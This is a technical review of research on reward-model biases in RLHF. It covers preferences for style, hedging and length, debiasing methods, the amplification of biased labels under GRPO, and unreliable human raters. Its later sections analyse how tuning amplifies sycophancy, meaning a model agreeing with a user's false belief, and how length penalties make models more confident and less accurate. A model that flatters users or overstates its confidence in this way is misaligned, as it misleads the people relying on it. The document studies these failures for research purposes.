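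A bias problem can easily include the user's opinion about the answer. If the user writes "Surely Linda is a feminist bank teller?", a high score for that answer may reflect agreement with the user as well as the conjunction fallacy. Tuning can strengthen a preference for agreement, so researchers should measure it separately by testing the same problem with and without the user's opinion.

The researchers also tested whether the reward models preferred particular language models' writing. They measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. An answer counted as close to a model's style if that model assigned it a much higher probability than the others did. The correlations between closeness to a model's style and reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers close to the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct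 (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37).

This is weaker evidence than the hedging result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign higher probability to good answers, in which case the reward models could be responding to quality. The analysis also pooled raw scores from 2,400 prompts, although these scores have no common zero across prompts. Still, if one language model writes all the textbook-style replies and a person writes the plain ones, a researcher could mistake a preference for that model's style for a preference for explanations. It would be safer to have several writers produce every kind of reply.

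### Structure, jargon and vagueness compared with human judgments

A reward model's preference for a style isn't necessarily a fault, because people may find that style more useful. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. The study covered length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, with 100 questions for each.

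To build a pair, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both answers carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment counted. The four reward models were all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

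The vagueness result is especially relevant to textbook-style replies. The vague answers mentioned many aspects of a topic without explaining any in depth, which can make an answer sound knowledgeable. The reward models preferred them about 61% of the time and disagreed with human judgments in more than half of the pairs. In this case, though, the researchers made the human judgments themselves because the questions required expertise.

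The structure figure should be read with some caution because the appendix gives the same GPT-4o instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.

To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. Raters chose the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

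The 65.5% and 89.5% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that training exaggerated the preference for structured answers. If two answers differed only in structure, the Bradley-Terry model would fit the 65.5% figure with a reward gap of about 0.64. Every such pair would have the same gap, so the structured answer would always score higher. Even a slight tendency among raters can therefore become a nearly universal preference when researchers count which answer scores higher.

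*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows the same problem in a single example, with two answers to a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other has bold text and several paragraphs but invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the invented explanation higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. That gap of about 0.016 predicts that 50.4% of raters would prefer the false answer. FsfairX therefore failed to reward accuracy, but it was almost indifferent between the two answers and showed no strong preference for formatting.

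### Removing a style preference from the scores

If a reward model represents a feature such as hedging in a simple way, it may be possible to remove that feature's effect without retraining. *One Bias After Another* does this using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an answer. The method uses the activations just before the final score, which form a long list, or vector, $h$.

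The first step is to collect pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as direct and hedged versions of the same answer. The next is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction $p$ of length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}} \rVert}$$

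For a new answer, $p \cdot h$ measures how far its activations extend in this direction. The method subtracts that part and calculates the score from what remains:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In many reward models, the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights $w$. The correction then changes the gap between answers 1 and 2 by a simple amount:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (w \cdot p)\,\big(p \cdot (h_1 - h_2)\big)$$

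Suppose a reward model scores a hedged correct answer 1.0 lower than a direct wrong one, so $\Delta = -1.0$. If the hedged answer is 2.0 higher along the hedging direction and the model's weight on that direction is −1.5, hedging contributes −3.0 to the gap. Without that contribution, the correct answer would score 2.0 higher than the wrong one.

The method worked well for hedging. In the four newer models, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 9 to 31 points before the correction and by less than 2 points after it. OpenAssistant's model became slightly more accurate with the hedge. The gap between the AllenAI model's accuracy on normal and long solutions fell from 25 points to 6. Results for answer order varied by model. Applying the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

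But the direction can also contain useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label the reward model preferred correlated with whether it had ranked that answer first. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. A half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

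The method worked poorly for agreement with the user. On the academic questions, the correction lowered the rate at which AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also lowered the rate at which the model followed correct suggestions, from 83% to 37%. The direction seems to represent agreement in general, whether or not the user is right. The researchers argue that a single direction also can't capture a preference for a model's writing style, because that preference is too closely tied to content and too dependent on the prompt.

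Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained the reward models. They added jargon, length or another feature to rejected answers, which taught the models that the feature alone does not make an answer better. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the models' original preference had already matched people's.

### Why correcting or matching length is not enough

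The simplest approach is to correct for length alone. One published correction estimates how scores usually change with length and subtracts that amount. Shinoda and colleagues tested length-only correction on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the incorrect one does.

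| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 88% | 50% | 71.3% |
| Scores corrected for length | 60% | 80% | 71.3% |

The correction reversed the reward model's preference for elaborate answers. The model improved by 30 points on the hard pairs, but it did not get better overall at identifying correct answers.

Shinoda and colleagues' own method targets five features at once: length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. It finds the network's units whose activations follow these features most closely and replaces their values with typical ones. For FsfairX, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the original on both easy and hard pairs, so the method avoided the trade-off mainly by changing very little.

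*BiasReducer* also corrects for several features at once, choosing them by measuring how strongly the scores depend on each in a new set of answers. On pairs chosen so that style and human preference conflict, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from about 33% to 51%, a large improvement but still only as good as guessing. The developer also has to list the possible features in advance, so the method would miss a preference for answers that name a bias unless it was on the list.

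Correcting for one feature can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model against Skywork Llama 8B, the leaderboard's top reward model. In some runs they subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
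|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

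Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to a shift in what tuning reinforced. Hedges take up words, and reward models already penalise them, so removing hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer and raise its score. A severe length penalty may also remove useful content, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the loss in accuracy. In either case, someone measuring only length would have judged the correction successful.

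Testing a correction on a fixed set of answers can miss such problems. Suppose one policy's short answers are no more confident than its long ones, while another policy's short answers are its most confident. Penalising length would make only the second policy more confident, even if the reward model and the test answers were the same for both. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that results on fixed answers cannot always show whether a correction worked or moved the bias elsewhere, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

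They also retested the length correction from the RM-Bench example on five reward models. When they pooled answers to all prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in magnitude. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the relation with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to a single prompt, so the comparison within prompts is the relevant one.

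A similar problem arises when a researcher writes replies of equal length to a bias problem. Suppose a textbook-style reply and a plain reply reach the same conclusion, and their reward gap is the sum of four separate contributions. The numbers are invented:

| Contribution to the gap, textbook-style minus plain | Original replies | Textbook-style reply cut to the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.6 | 0.0 |
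| Structure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Explaining the right principle | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total reward gap | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The researcher shortened the textbook-style reply by cutting a sentence that said "probable" can have more than one meaning. This removed the length penalty but also made the reply sound more confident, so the score gap grew. The researcher might conclude that the reward model gives higher scores for stating the principle, although the principle has no effect on the score.

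A textbook-style reply can also score lower than a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to logic. A reward model that penalises padding might score a careful 400-word explanation of the conjunction rule below a short wrong answer. The score for such a reply, whether high or low, would not show whether the reward model responds to the principle.

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing right and wrong conclusions written in the same style, as in the six-reply design for the Linda problem. Both replies have the same length, structure and confidence, so the effects of those features cancel if each feature changes the scores of right and wrong answers equally. To check this, researchers can write each reply in direct and hedged versions, with and without a list, and see whether the score gap between right and wrong answers stays about the same.

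Another useful control is a reply that explains an irrelevant principle. It could match the explanation of the conjunction fallacy in length, layout and confident tone, but describe the sunk-cost fallacy before concluding that option (a) is more probable. If this reply scored as well as the relevant explanation, the reward model would be rewarding the appearance of a textbook answer. If it scored much lower, the content of the explanation would matter too, although the score might depend only on whether the explanation is on the same topic as the question.

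## A reward model trained on biased labels, and the model tuned on it

Controls for style can show what a reward model favours, but not what a policy will learn from it. Horter and colleagues measured this by tuning a policy against a reward model trained on data with three biased labels for every correct one. The tuned policy gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. Since a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer, some step must have amplified the bias.

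### Turning bias problems into comparisons

The questions came from two datasets. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the smaller one, BRU. A psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer. They cover eight kinds of error. Forty questions are about base rates, 35 are about the regression fallacy (mistaking a return to average for a real change) and 15 are about conjunctions. The rest cover sample size, overconfidence, anchoring, sunk costs and the gambler's fallacy.

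The larger dataset, CogBias, has 30,000 tests of 30 biases in business decisions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote a control and a treatment template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details from 200 scenarios (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*). One test covers anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. A marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, this choice follows a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

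Malberg and colleagues asked other researchers not to train models on these tests, but gave Horter and colleagues permission. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, and used the remaining 29,000 tests.

They reduced each question to two answers. For BRU, they kept the correct answer and had a language model pick the option that best matched the bias. For CogBias, they used the dataset's own bias measure to find the least and most biased options. That measure compares answers to the control and treatment versions, because questions like the one about the budget have no correct answer. "Correct" in the CogBias results therefore often means least biased, which is a weaker standard than the rule of probability that determines the correct answer to the Linda problem.

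The researchers then simulated the raters. In the main experiment, each training question appeared in four comparisons, and the biased answer won three of them. The reward model and the policy both started from Mistral 7B, a small language model released in 2023. Each CogBias prompt ended with an instruction to choose A or B, and the policy could reply with at most 15 tokens.

### What the policy learned

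Before tuning, the policy chose the correct CogBias answer 42.4% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the policy showed little sign of understanding the questions, although some replies may have named neither option. The table gives its accuracy after tuning, based on ten replies to each of 2,900 test questions. In weighted training, the researchers gave less weight to comparisons that looked biased.

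| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A run in which the number of biased labels varied at random between questions gave almost the same results as balanced labels (49.3% and 83.7%).

The BRU results followed the same pattern. With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training lowered accuracy from about 41% to about 10%, while weighted training raised it from the same starting point to 49.2%. The test set had only 21 questions, and the gain from weighted training was not statistically significant, though the difference between the two kinds of training was.

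### How three-quarters of the labels became almost all of the answers

Horter and colleagues say the collapse is to be expected from a model that learns to predict imperfect labels. But a policy that reproduced the labels exactly would still be right 25% of the time. The following calculation, which is not in their study, suggests what caused the rest of the collapse.

Their version of the Bradley-Terry model includes a rationality constant, $\beta$, which describes how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. Earlier formulas here set it to 1. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap, the biased answer's score minus the correct answer's. The loss from one question's four comparisons is

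$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -3\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 3/4$, which means that

$$\beta\Delta = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

The fitted gap is 1.1 with $\beta = 1$, 2.2 with $\beta = 0.5$, and 11 with $\beta = 0.1$. Changing the constant changes the size of the gap, but the biased answer still scores higher. This is consistent with the results: policies trained with fixed constants of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all got roughly 1.7% of the CogBias questions right.

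A gap of 1.1 predicts that 75% of raters will favour the biased answer, which matches the labels. So a reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still produce a policy that is far more biased than they are, because tuning exaggerates the bias.

The researchers tuned the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that became well known through the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The policy answers the same question several times, four in the CogBias experiment, and the reward model scores each answer. GRPO then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

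$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose two of the four answers are biased and score 1.1, while the two correct ones score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.55, so the biased answers have an advantage of 1 and the correct ones −1. If the gap were only 0.1, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.05, and the advantages would still be 1 and −1. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) explain in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the level or scale of the rewards, so when there are only two possible answers, it matters only which one scores higher.

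The penalty on a correct answer also grows as correct answers become rarer. If three of the four answers are biased, each biased answer has an advantage of about 0.6 and the correct one has −1.7. Mroueh (2025) derives this pattern for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*: once the rewarded answer is common, GRPO penalises the alternative more than it reinforces the rewarded answer. This is useful when the reward marks correct solutions, but here the reward favours biased answers, so training drives out the correct ones.

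The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy from abandoning the correct answer completely. Write $p_0$ for the policy's original probability of giving the higher-scoring answer, $p$ for the final probability and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. For groups of two answers with fixed scores, Vojnovic and Yun find that training settles at

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+4\lambda p_0}\right)$$

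The size of the reward gap doesn't appear in this formula. Horter and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04, and the policy initially failed to give the correct answer about 58% of the time. Using 0.58 for $p_0$ gives a final probability of about 98% for the biased answer. Solving the more general condition for groups of four gives about 99%.

The observed result, 1.8% correct, is very close to these predictions, but some of the agreement is probably luck. The formula assumes that training runs until the policy stops changing, and it describes questions used in training, while the researchers tested new ones. They also report the policy's answers but not the fitted reward gaps, so the value of 1.1 remains a prediction.

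The older RLHF objective could also produce the collapse. Unlike GRPO, it takes account of the size of the gap, but with such a weak penalty, a gap of 1.1 would be more than enough.

The same reasoning makes the balanced-label result harder to interpret. Equal numbers of biased and correct labels imply no gap between the two answers' scores, but a trained reward model will rarely score them exactly the same. GRPO could amplify these small differences until the policy was nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. The 47.9% average could come from such a policy or from one that is right about half the time on each question.

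Longer answers would weaken this effect. If the policy writes paragraphs, the scores in a group also vary with length, confidence and structure, which increases the standard deviation, so a small gap between right and wrong conclusions could have little influence. The near-total collapse depends partly on having only two answers to score.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

To prevent the collapse, Horter and colleagues gave each comparison its own rationality constant. A language model acting as a judge estimated the probability $D_i$ that the winning answer in comparison $i$ reflected a bias. The constant was then

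$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which a comparison becomes suspect, and $k$ controls how sharply its weight falls there. For CogBias, the researchers used $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$. A comparison with an estimated bias of 0.3 has a weight of 0.95. At 0.4 the weight is 0.5, and at 0.5 it is only 0.05.

The judge for CogBias was an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The researchers gave it both answers, in each order, and had it choose the more biased one. They then converted its internal scores for the two choices into a probability. For BRU they used a much stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking.

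A second calculation, also not in the study, shows when this weighting can change the outcome. Write $\beta_b$ for the weight of each comparison that the biased answer won and $\beta_c$ for the weight of the one that the correct answer won. The loss is now

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -3\log\sigma(\beta_b\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta_c\Delta)$$

The slope of the loss at $\Delta = 0$ is $(\beta_c - 3\beta_b)/2$. If the slope is positive, the loss is smallest at a negative gap, where the correct answer scores higher. One correct label therefore outweighs three biased ones only if it has more than three times the weight of each.

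If the judge gives the biased answer 0.5 and the correct one 0.3, each biased label gets a weight of 0.05 and the correct label gets 0.95, far more than the three biased labels' total of 0.15. If the judge is less certain and gives the answers 0.42 and 0.38, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65, and the three biased labels outweigh the correct one with a total of 1.05. With five biased labels, the correct label needs more than five times the weight of each biased one, which may be why accuracy was lower in that row of the table.

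The calculation also shows why the weight has to depend on which answer won. The researchers tried basing it on the question alone, so that comparisons about a tempting problem counted less whichever answer the rater chose. This gives $\beta_b$ and $\beta_c$ the same value, so it can't reverse a 3-to-1 majority. On BRU, the resulting policy was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when the weight depended on the winning answer.

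The method's success on each bias depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The CogBias judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs overall. It was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the 29 biases, and on each of these the weighted training improved the policy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. On four others, the judge was less than 55% accurate and the improvement was at most 1 percentage point. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore combines nearly complete success on most biases with nearly complete failure on a few.

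Horter and colleagues suggest that models recognise biases more easily than they avoid them because pretraining data includes descriptions of biases. This could explain how a small model can judge biases it doesn't avoid itself. The original BRU study offers some support for this, though its models are now old. GPT-4 answered 33.2% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an option, while GPT-4o, a related model, named the exact bias in 65% of them and a synonym or broader category in another 15%. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-4 to define the relevant bias and look for it, its accuracy rose to 79.0%.

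However, a good judge of bias is close to an answer key. The researchers corrected the CogBias judge using a small set of labelled examples and chose the threshold and steepness whose results best separated correct answers from biased ones in validation data. They compared their method with fixed and random weights. Comparing it with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would be more revealing, because it would show whether the simulated human labels helped.

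The weighting also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0% after. The change in Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was small and not statistically significant.

### How far the result extends

Horter and colleagues show that biased labels can make a policy biased, but they chose the proportion of biased labels themselves. Ordinary preference data may contain a much smaller proportion, or none on a particular kind of problem. It also covers many subjects, so a reward model would have to learn about probability from comparisons that are mostly about something else.

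CogBias has only one pair of templates for each bias, so the policy's training and test questions shared the same structure. A policy could do well by learning a rule for each template, such as ignoring the number in the anchoring question, without reasoning more carefully on other kinds of questions.

The researchers ran one test of transfer, in which they gave 100 anchoring questions from CogBias to the policy trained on BRU with weighting. It was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untuned model. The improvement was statistically significant, but both figures are below chance, so this is weak evidence that the policy had learned to avoid anchoring in general.

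The policy also only had to choose an option. A longer answer would give the reward model more to evaluate, which could either expose a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive.

### Biases in real preference labels

In the calculation, the biased answer comes out ahead if even a slim majority of raters choose it, but no published study appears to have counted how often the raters behind real preference data do so on classic judgment problems. Several papers discuss the possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists biases that could affect raters, including risk aversion, a tendency to agree, and favouring whatever comes first or last. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a rater's state can shift many labels in the same direction even if raters work independently. If so, collecting more labels might not help.

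Raters' explanations provide some evidence that they focus on substance. For the *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) dataset, raters wrote down why they preferred an answer, and a language model classified their reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors such as similarity to the prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that their instructions to concentrate on substance worked.

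People don't always know what influenced their choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings. A rater who falls for the conjunction fallacy would probably say they chose the answer because it fits Linda's description, and a classifier could reasonably label that reason as correctness.

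*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices. In four trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials. One participant picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

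This is good evidence that people can invent explanations afterwards, but weaker evidence about the labels. The participants chose before the switch, and a normal labelling task would have recorded their choices correctly. Some may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, as 40% showed some awareness of the switches. Participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%, which is a more direct reason for concern about the labels. It suggests that many of them are unstable, though it doesn't show that they lean towards a known bias.

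Random errors and shared biases affect a reward model differently. If 90% of raters prefer the better answer, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers' scores is about 2.2. Reversing 30% of the labels at random leaves 66% of them favouring the better answer and reduces the gap to about 0.7, but the better answer still scores higher. Random reversals put the worse answer ahead on average only if they affect more than half the labels, whereas a bias shared by most raters puts it ahead without any reversals.

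Wu measured the effect of random errors by reversing labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset and training reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for that model and 33% for a larger one. A small drop in accuracy can therefore accompany a large loss of information.

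Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the same number of labels on clear comparisons left it largely intact. Problems that confuse raters may therefore be especially vulnerable, although Wu did not test judgment problems.

Wu also used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were reversed, the reward model's choices were no better than random ones, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen responses still kept rising as the number of candidates increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

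The majority verdict can also depend on which raters a developer includes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. With a method like GRPO, a reversed majority could have a large effect. The raters were judging values, though, so the result doesn't show how often raters get probability wrong.

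The best available figures for the conjunction fallacy still come from psychology experiments. If raters split as Tversky and Kahneman's students did over the two arguments about Linda, the reward model would score the invalid argument about 0.6 higher. If those were the only two answers, GRPO would treat this gap the same as the 1.1 gap in the 3-to-1 experiment.

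## When a reward gap predicts the change in the tuned model

Unlike GRPO, the older RLHF objective depends on the size of the reward gap. It has an exact solution, so a researcher who knows the reward gap and the policy's starting behaviour can calculate in advance how the tuned policy should behave.

### How tuning changes an answer's probability

Take a single prompt. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ before tuning, $\pi(y)$ for the probability afterwards, $r(y)$ for the answer's score and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. Tuning aims to maximise

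$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation attaches this condition to the objective with a multiplier $\mu$, then sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

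$$r(y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Only $r(y)$ and the logarithm vary from answer to answer. The logarithm must therefore equal $r(y)/\lambda$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength, then rescales. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a proof that no other policy does as well. The formula is older than RLHF. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

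When there are two answers, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. If the biased answer scores $\Delta$ higher than the correct one, tuning multiplies the odds of the biased answer by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$.

Suppose a policy gives the biased answer 40% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and the penalty is 0.5. The odds start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying them by $e^2$, about 7.4, gives 4.9, so the tuned policy gives the biased answer about 83% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the figure would be 64%.

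With a penalty of 1 and a reward gap of 1, a policy that started out giving the biased answer 50% of the time would end up giving it 73% of the time, which is also the share of raters that the gap predicts will favour it. Weaker penalties make the policy's preference stronger than the raters'.

Developers often use much weaker penalties. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tuned policies with a penalty of 0.05. With that penalty, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about 485 million. Training usually stops long before the odds change that much, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

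### Why a bias score can move the other way

Decoy and framing problems need a comparison between two versions, and the formula predicts that tuning can change the bias score even when the reward gap is the same in both. Suppose a policy chooses the target 50% of the time in the control version and 60% in the treatment version, which gives a bias score of 0.10. Suppose also that the reward model favours the target by 1 point in both versions, so it has no decoy effect. With a penalty of 0.5, the two rates rise to about 88% and 92%, and the bias score falls to about 0.04.

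The policy seems to have become less biased, but it has only run out of room near 100%. With low starting rates, the same reward model makes the policy look more biased:

| Reward gap, control and treatment | Rates before tuning | Bias score before | Rates after tuning | Bias score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 50% and 60% | 0.10 | 88% and 92% | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 5% and 10% | 0.05 | 28% and 45% | 0.17 |
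| 1.0 and 1.2 | 50% and 60% | 0.10 | 88% and 94% | 0.06 |

In the last row, the reward model has a decoy effect, since its gap grows by 0.2 in the treatment version, but the bias score still falls.

Log odds avoid the problem. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the policy's rates in the control and treatment versions before tuning, $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ for the rates afterwards, and $\text{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Applying the formula to each version and subtracting gives

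$$\big[\text{logit}(p_1') - \text{logit}(p_0')\big] - \big[\text{logit}(p_1) - \text{logit}(p_0)\big] = \frac{D}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the change in the reward gap between versions, as in the decoy calculation. In the first two rows $D$ is zero, and the difference in log odds does not change. In the third it rises by 0.4. When a policy can also choose the decoy, the same relation holds for the odds of the target against the competitor.

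A researcher who compared reward gaps with ordinary bias scores might therefore find no relationship, or a negative one, even if every policy followed the formula exactly.

### When many answers reach the same conclusion

A policy can word the same conclusion in thousands of ways, and each wording has its own score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend the calculation to this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any conclusion that an observer can recognise in an answer.

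Write $p$ for the share of the policy's answers that agree with the user before tuning. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over those answers, and $M_0$ the same average over the answers that correct the user. The share after tuning is

$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

so agreement rises if $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. A policy that almost never agrees, or almost always does, changes little unless the two averages are very different.

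If the penalty is strong and tuning changes the model little, the direction of the change depends on a simpler quantity, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. This is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the policy writes it.

A weaker penalty gives the highest-scoring answers more influence, which can reverse the direction of the change in the share of biased replies. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which can be adapted to the Linda problem. Suppose every biased reply scores 1, while one in ten correct replies is an excellent explanation that scores 3 and the other nine score 0. The mean reward gap is 0.7 in favour of the biased replies. If 40% of the policy's replies are biased at first, a penalty of 2 raises that share to 45%, while a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 11%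 because the excellent explanation then makes up most of the replies.

The study also traces the mean reward gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes them exactly, the gap equals the average log odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. That average can be negative even if raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, suppose nine-tenths of the biased replies beat any correct reply by 60 to 40, while the other tenth are so garbled that they lose by 99 to 1. The average is

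$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{60}{40} - 0.1 \times \ln\frac{99}{1} \approx -0.09$$

so the mean reward gap is slightly negative, although raters prefer the biased reply in 90% of pairs.

In this example, the biased share would rise from 40% to 57% with a penalty of 0.5, despite the negative gap, because tuning soon eliminates the garbled replies. A count of pairwise wins can therefore give the wrong sign for the mean reward gap, and the mean reward gap can give the wrong sign for the change in the policy. $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the quantities to compare.

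Fitted scores can also reverse the raters' average preference when the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. In a four-answer example from the study, the raters' average log odds favoured agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favoured correction by 0.07.

Raters may favour agreement out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

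### Testing the prediction on agreement with users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 replies.

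For all three reward models, the mean reward gap favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Some of this preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging style, since the two sets of instructions produced different styles of reply and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

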